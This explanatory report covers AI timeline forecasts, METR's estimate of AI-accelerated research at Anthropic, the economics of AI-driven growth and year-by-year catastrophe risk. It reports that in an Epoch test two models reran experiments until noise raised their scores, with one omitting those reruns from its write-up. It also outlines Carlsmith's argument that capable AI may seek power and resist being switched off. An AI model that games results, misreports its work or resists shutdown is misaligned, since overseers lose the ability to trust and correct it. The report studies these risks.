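| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
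| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The medians do not show how long the tails were. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, assuming companies went as fast as they technically could. Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030. The two used the same model and agreed fairly well about 2027, but differed by forty years about the slowest plausible outcome.

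### METR's estimate at Anthropic

The November change came mostly from one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled on well-defined tasks, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

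METR was confident that computing power could not explain the current acceleration, since growth in training compute had not sped up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

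Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI alone. Roughly, progress exceeds its old pace by 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which added to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

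In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They estimated the date in four ways, and three gave 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how far it had automated its research tasks gave late 2027. The staff's estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The fourth estimate came from running the full model many times with different values for its unknown quantities and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median of those runs was February 2027.

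This last method deserves some suspicion. If fewer than one run in 25 matched, the result comes from unusual runs, and the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but could not settle on one. When they also required a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth since May then looked less steep than in most of the other runs. The agreement among the simpler methods is also weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on evidence from the same company.

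A forecast that assumes no slowdown also leaves out the chance that one will happen. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance that companies or governments will delay it beyond that year. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%.

### Reasons to doubt 2027

Readers can check little of METR's evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

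In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also doubt that METR can be a real check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

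Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR handled the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The acceleration is also much harder to see in Anthropic's released models, as Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although he finds the report convincing. With only public models, one can argue that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

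METR listed further problems, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR found no major obstacle to another year of fast progress, but its view changed several times during the project and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

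Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on work closer to what a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

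On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for that. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both systems reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and both noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A human therefore has to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

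Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method during training, but they still didn't match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called recent progress "exceptionally fast". Their test covers only one invention, and it compares AI with a paper that succeeded, when many human projects produce nothing comparable. The models without prior knowledge of the method were also older than the internal models METR studied.

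Epoch's result and METR's are compatible, because METR measured how much AI helps human researchers and Epoch measured what AI can do without them. But for a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, AI would have to go from producing a small fraction of one good paper to outperforming the best human researchers in about a year. Another Epoch study suggests that models can score well on benchmarks and still perform poorly at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the index behind METR's estimate.

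Earlier in the year, forecasters had thought a large acceleration improbable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, triple the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. METR's estimate of a doubling at one company is now most of the way to that tripling. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers mostly agreed on the path from coding help to AI that makes discoveries by itself, but disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

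Some of the people most worried about AI still think it is less likely than not to surpass human researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving that year, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. In a November interview, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to a Japanese account carried by HeadTopics (2026). Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the two forecasts are closer than the percentages suggest.

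Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, which would give people about eight years with such AI before 2036 instead of five. LEAP's members last gave dates for AGI about six months before METR published its report, so they have not had a chance to react in the same way.

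## How fast the economy will change

Even if forecasters knew exactly when AI would match human workers, they still wouldn't know how quickly everything else would change. One projection, based on what AI can do now, is that it will add less than 4% to US output by 2075. Other economists have described conditions under which output could grow by 30% a year. Forecasters with low estimates put most weight on diffusion lag, the delay between the invention of a technology and its main effect on the economy. Those with high estimates emphasise feedback, in which AI takes over both production and research, so that growth leads to faster growth.

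### Why electricity took forty years

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Neither share reached half until the 1920s.

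The delay in factories came mostly from their layout. A single large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with one big motor, changed nothing else, and gained almost nothing. Larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. As Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, factories could then do without the heavy overhead shafts and move into light, single-storey buildings, where managers arranged the machines in the order the work was done.

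Rebuilding was expensive, and David's explanation, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that it was unprofitable to replace a factory that still worked. Once owners did rebuild, the gains were broad, with productivity growing faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. Steam's gains had also been delayed. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

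David's explanation applies only partly to AI. A law firm can subscribe to a chatbot without rebuilding its office, so software should spread faster than electric motors did. Robots are more like the motors, since a factory owner has to buy them and often redesign the building. Firms that use only software still have to decide who checks the work and who answers for mistakes, and many will have to reorganise before they gain much.

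Economists expect adoption to take time even if the technology is very good. Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of American working hours generative AI would assist. The share was about 3% in 2024, and in the rapid scenario the median economist expected it to reach only 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

Electrification alone is thin evidence for a general rule, though. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls it a good comparison but gives equal weight to two others. Radical new technologies did not drive the productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers finally produced in the 1990s lasted only about ten years. If AI follows the pattern of computers, its boom could arrive late and end well before 2076.

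### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their general account of AI's future on diffusion lag. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they compare AI's likely importance to that of the Industrial Revolution.

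Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products from them, and getting people to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used coding as an example. The invention is the large language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, adaptation, society gets used to software that people tailor to their own needs. A better language model speeds up only the start of this sequence.

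In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected to the word "normal" because a change on the scale of electricity is "pretty abnormal" even if it takes decades. He and Narayanan may agree about the size of the change and disagree mainly about its speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, maintained that their argument would hold even if AI started to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. For example, a model that redesigns itself still can't make a hospital change its procedures. By July 2026 Narayanan had added a condition. In a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds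 better AI that then builds better AI again, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The pair have also looked for signs of self-improvement. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, they concluded from two early case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. People still ran that research, so the estimated speedup doesn't meet Narayanan's condition, but it does make the condition more important than when he added it.

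Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome for a world with much more advanced AI, but say they don't know what comes after that. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. Their argument is therefore much more informative about 2036 than about 2076.

### Small gains from today's AI

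The American economist Daron Acemoglu has made one of the lowest estimates of what AI will add to the economy. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks he expected AI to affect over ten years (a little under 5%) by the average saving he expected on each (about 15%). This gives a gain of roughly 0.7%, which Karger and colleagues report as 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate is low because he judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of little value or that AI could not yet do them reliably.

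The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the two inputs. With 40% of tasks and a 30% saving, the same multiplication gives 12%. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with several others, including Bergeaud's estimate of 6% to 12% over ten to twenty years. Acemoglu's method also leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research, which could produce the largest gains.

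*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of US output. AI would raise output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to growth would be strongest in the early 2030s and eventually shrink to a permanent addition of less than 0.04 percentage points a year, which Arnon attributes to shifts between sectors of the economy. An extra 3.7% equals about a year and a half of growth at 2.5%, so Americans in 2075 would be about as rich as they would otherwise have been in mid-2076.

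This projection is for AI much like today's. The University of Pennsylvania research group that published it, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, warns that it rests on limited data about AI's early effects and that new developments could change it significantly.

### How growth could speed itself up

Economists usually trace growth to three sources: more capital (such as machines, buildings and software), more labour, and higher productivity, which means getting more out of the same capital and labour. Capital and labour count in proportion to their shares of national income, and labour's share in the US is about 55%. That gives a simple equation:

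growth in output = growth in productivity + 0.45 × growth in capital + 0.55 × growth in labour

Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year, labour by 0.6%, and capital at the same rate as output. Output then grows by 2.4% a year (1 + 0.45 × 2.4 + 0.55 × 0.6), close to the recent US rate. Labour limits growth because a country can't simply produce more workers to raise output.

If AI and robots could do every job, firms could add labour by building more of them, so labour could grow as fast as capital. If both grew at the same rate as output, the equation would become growth = 1% + growth, which no steady rate can satisfy. As long as productivity kept improving, the growth rate would have to keep rising.

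Automated research would add to the effect, because a larger economy could pay for more automated researchers, who would raise productivity faster. A rough way to represent both effects is to let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = 2.5% × √(output ÷ today's output)

Growth reaches 5% when the economy is four times its present size and 10% when it is sixteen times its present size. It would be only 2.9% after ten years, 5% after 40, 10% after 60 and 30% after about 73, and output would become infinite after 80. (The square root is an arbitrary choice, and a stronger dependence on size would bring all these dates forward.) Real output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before year 80. But a self-accelerating economy can look ordinary for decades, so an unremarkable growth rate in 2036 would be weak evidence about 2076.

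Some economists take such models seriously as forecasts. According to Karger and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which automating both production and research makes growth accelerate in this way. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of "explosive growth", far above recent trends, by 2100 if AI can substitute for human labour in all kinds of work. They listed regulation, physical constraints and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend as reasons it might not happen.

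The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Whether this process fades or accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.2%, and that to a further 0.04%, and so on, the total is only 1.25%. If each 1% leads to more than another 1%, the improvements keep getting larger.

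The writer Ramez Naam thinks AI is well short of that point. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated from the available data that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and he concedes that he could be underestimating AI, as forecasters repeatedly have. His estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic by about two months.

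### Tasks that resist automation

Feedback in the whole economy also depends on whether AI can do every task or only most of them. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI takes over 80 of them at almost no cost. People must still do the other 20, so each worker can produce at most five times as much as before, however good AI becomes at its share. A fivefold gain over ten years is growth of about 17% a year. Over forty years, as with electricity, it is only about 4%.

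When a product becomes very cheap to make, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things that are still expensive, such as care or housing. Further progress on the cheap product then adds less and less to overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music become more expensive relative to manufactured goods because musicians can't become much more productive.

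The counterargument is that AI could also take over the remaining 20 hours. If it took over half of them, the limit would rise from fivefold to tenfold, and if it took over all of them, there would be no limit from labour. So the case for explosive growth depends on AI being able to do the last and hardest tasks, including physical ones. It also depends on people being willing to let it, since they may prefer a human judge or nurse even if a machine is just as good.

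Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the biological progress people would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He expected a speed-up of roughly tenfold rather than hundredfold because experiments take time, and some can't start until others have finished.

Amodei's claim is about discoveries, which would have to go through further steps to affect the economy. If all research, not only biology, went ten times faster, and firms used every result at once, productivity growth of 1% a year would become about 10%. The second condition is implausible because firms take time to adopt new discoveries. Amodei is also far more optimistic about the results in medicine than LEAP's experts are. He suggested that people might live to about 150 after a century's worth of progress is compressed in this way, while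 the median expert forecast a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100 even if AI progress is rapid.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050. The growth figures for 2050 are average annual rates from 2045 to 2049.

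| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth, rapid AI progress | Adults working or seeking work, rapid | Wealth held by richest tenth, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% | 80% |

No group's median came near 30% growth, the tenfold increase that writers on explosive growth have discussed. Economists forecast 2.5% growth for 2030, which is close to the recent rate. That is still optimistic, because an ageing population slows growth and the two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were 1.3% and 1.6%.

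The 3.5% growth that economists forecast for the rapid scenario would still make a large difference over time. An economy growing at 3.5% doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. By 2050, US output would be about $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast. But growth this fast has many precedents. The US averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

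The economists gave several reasons why machines that surpass people at most tasks by 2030 would add only one percentage point to economic growth. The most common was that new technologies take time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Other economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips, trade wars or falling immigration, and some thought that mass departures from the workforce or social unrest could reduce output.

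If the lag is forty years, as it was for electricity, and starts in 2030, it would end in 2070. The main gains would then come after the period the survey covers, and growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s would be a poor guide to growth in the 2060s and 2070s.

There are also reasons to think the medians are too cautious. The survey showed respondents the historical data prominently, which may have kept their answers close to it. The medians also don't reflect that a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more for 2050 in the rapid scenario. When LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, their median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the original figure. But their forecasts of the economy were nearly the same as in the original, which fits Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree more about AI's effects than about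 its pace.

#### Work and wealth

Without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, the median economist expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 58.3% by 2050. Some of this fall is due to an ageing population. To separate the effect of AI from that of ageing, Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts for rapid AI progress (55%) and slow progress (59.2%). Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million workers, which they rounded to 10 million.

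Here too, the economists considered outcomes more extreme than the median possible. Their combined answers for the rapid scenario give about a one in seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

Unemployment, by contrast, hardly changes in these forecasts. The median economist expected it to be 6% in both 2030 and 2050 in the rapid scenario. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay low even if far fewer people work. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment much higher, to between 10% and 20% within five years.

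The richest tenth of US households owned 71% of the country's wealth in 2023. Economists expected their share to reach 75% by 2050 overall and 80% in the rapid scenario, which would be the highest since the late 1930s. They still expected the middle household's income to rise in the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of $100,000 in 2050, up from about $81,000 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. But they expected workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45%, so more of the gains would go to people who own companies and other assets.

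Some models of full automation have harsher results. In one by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Wages collapse because a worker who competes with a machine can't earn much more than the machine costs. The economists' forecasts of moderate growth and rising household income depend on people still being needed for much of the work.

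Rich and poor countries may not benefit equally either. In the tenth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario was growth of 5% in advanced economies, up from about 2% a year recently, and close to 6% in emerging and developing economies, up from 4.4% in 2025. The output of poorer countries would take more than 70 years to double relative to that of richer ones at the forecast rates, compared with about 30 years at recent rates.

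Several panellists expected this because poor countries have usually grown by moving workers from farms into factories, and robots could bring those factories back to rich countries. The experts were very uncertain. The median expert gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

### Ten years and fifty years of growth

Differences in growth rates that seem small over ten years become very large over fifty. The table shows how many times its starting size the economy would be if it grew at a constant rate.

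| Annual growth | Whose figure | After 10 years | After 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | Economists, overall | 1.28 | 3.4 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid scenario | 1.41 | 5.6 |
| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid scenario | 1.68 | 13.2 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 13.8 | about 498,000 |

An economy growing at 5.3% a year would be about a third larger by 2036 than one growing at 2.5%, and nearly four times as large by 2076. A small error in the growth rate would therefore leave a forecast for 2036 roughly right but may make one for 2076 badly wrong.

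Physical limits almost certainly rule out the figure of 498,000. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, it would exceed that amount of sunlight in about 35 years. If the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 2% a year, it would take only about three years longer.

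Heat would become a problem sooner. After about 17 years, energy use would reach 1% of incoming sunlight. If that energy came from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet nearly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide does. The economy could avoid these limits if industry moved into space, or if most of the growth came from things that need very little energy, such as better software or medicines. But even with energy use held at 1% of sunlight, each unit of energy would have to produce more than 5,000 times as much economic output as it does now.

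None of this rules out a decade of explosive growth. If output grew by 30% a year for ten years, it would reach 13.8 times today's level. At today's efficiency, that would need about 280 terawatts, less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Explosive growth is therefore more plausible as a burst that ends when it meets some limit. If the economy grew by 30% a year for five years and by 2.5% a year for the next 45, it would be about 11 times its present size after fifty years. With a ten-year burst it would be 37 times its present size, and with a fifteen-year burst about 120 times.

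## The risk of catastrophe, year by year

The growth forecasts for 2076 apply only if no catastrophe interrupts the economy first. Forecasters usually give the risk of catastrophe as a single figure for a distant date, such as 10% by 2100. That total depends on the risk in each year until then, so two people who agree on it can disagree sharply about the next ten years.

To get through a period safely, humanity has to get through each year of it. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second and so on, the chance of a catastrophe by year T is:

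P(by year T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If the risk of catastrophe is 2% in the first year and 1% in the second, the risk over both years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%. This is slightly less than the sum of 3% because the second year's risk applies only if no catastrophe happens in the first.

The table compares three paths that all reach a cumulative risk of about 10% after fifty years. On the constant path, the hazard is 0.21% every year. On the front-loaded path, it is 0.9% a year for ten years, then 0.04%. On the rising path, it starts at about 0.008% and grows by the same amount each year, reaching about 0.4% in the fiftieth.

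| Hazard | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk in years 11 to 50 if the first ten pass safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 2.1% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Front-loaded | 8.6% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Rising | 0.5% | 10% | 9.6% |

In 2036, someone who expects the risk to be front-loaded could relax somewhat, while someone who expects it to rise over time would think nearly all of the danger was still to come.

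How the risk changes from year to year depends on what causes it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a dangerous system in the world and builds up for as long as the system is there. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more powerful system and depends on the size of the advance, not how long it takes. If most of the danger is step hazard and the big advance comes soon, most of the risk falls in the early years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the total risk would probably stop rising after the first superintelligence, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones. The second possibility assumes that the first superintelligence stays safe and can stop anyone from building a dangerous one later.

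In Gan's own example, the risk is concentrated very early. The example comes from the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75% over the roughly 18 months it would take, at full speed, to go from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. That is about 7% a month. The project suggests that outside assessors could hold each leading company to a risk limit such as 1% a month. A company exactly at that limit would still run a risk of 11% over a year and 70% over ten years, so the limit makes sense only for a short period.

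In Gan's model, slowing down makes people safer only if the time is used for safety research. Otherwise it leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A company that put all its computing power into safety research before resuming development could cut the 75% to 8%, if the research were productive enough. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and Gan's other inputs are mostly the AI Futures Project's judgements.

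### What LEAP's experts expect

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers for the slow and rapid scenarios, with the approximate yearly rates they imply.

| Period | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: yearly rate | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: yearly rate |
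| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe falls from 99% in 2030 to 95% in 2050. Dividing 95 by 99 gives 0.96, so if no catastrophe has happened by 2030, the chance of one in the next twenty years is about 4%, or 0.21% a year. The same rates give a risk by 2036 of about 0.4% if progress is slow and 2.2% if it is rapid, and a risk by 2076 of about 1.5% and 7.6%. An overall forecast would also have to account for how likely each scenario is.

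The yearly rate in the rapid scenario hardly changes until 2050, even though machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Anyone who thinks the danger comes mainly from that step should expect a spike around then, but forecasts for only three dates can't show a short spike. If all the risk between 2031 and 2050 fell in three years, the rate in those years would be about 1.4%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has the same problem when it converts older forecasts of engineered pandemics into yearly rates. The later its "time of perils" begins, the higher the rate must be during it to reach the same total.

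The yearly rates also come from the medians of separate questions, and the median person for 2030 may not be the median person for 2100. Suppose one panellist gives 0%, 2% and 10% for the three dates, a second gives 1% for all of them and a third gives 5% for all of them. The medians are 1%, 2% and 5%, which none of the three forecast. The first panellist puts all of the risk after 2030, and the other two put all of it before.

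In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures first. They also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some of those who gave AI a larger share thought it was becoming so involved in everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

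The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, a smaller AI-driven disaster will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

If such an event happens, the median expert sees a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. That makes the overall chance about 31% by 2035, and the hazard is a little under 4% a year both before and after that date. This is close to the constant path, and nearly twenty times the yearly rate for the larger catastrophe in the rapid scenario. If the forecast is right, serious AI accidents will probably happen well before 2050.

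### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's question has a predecessor in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues cite as evidence of lasting disagreement. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams and revised their answers over four stages. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

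Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts about AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
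| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both outcomes are extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet even the 10% threshold.

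The AI experts' probability of the first outcome was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise. The superforecasters put it about thirty times higher for 2031 to 2050 than for the years before, and the AI experts put it between five and six times higher.

Disagreement about when AI will match human workers explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do after it arrived. Sceptics argued that killing people in remote places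 would be extremely difficult and that people would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates in both groups. Among the five AI experts with the best scores, the median for the first outcome by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. But superforecasters scored better overall only because they predicted one another better, which may just mean that they are a small community and know each other's views.

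It is also unclear how hard the two sides tried to persuade each other. One participant later wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that the estimates took much less effort than people assume. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing such risks, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century.

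### A fifty-year forecast in six steps

A survey median gives little idea of how the catastrophe would happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, built a forecast for 2070 from an explicit argument. He focused on AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

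Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, influence or protection from being switched off, so such a system may seek power even if nobody intended it to. If people can't correct it, they could permanently lose control of their future. Carlsmith split this argument into six premises, gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the probabilities.

In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters answered the same questions, and Carlsmith discussed the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives both sets of answers, with the running product after each premise.

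| By 2070, if the premises above are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
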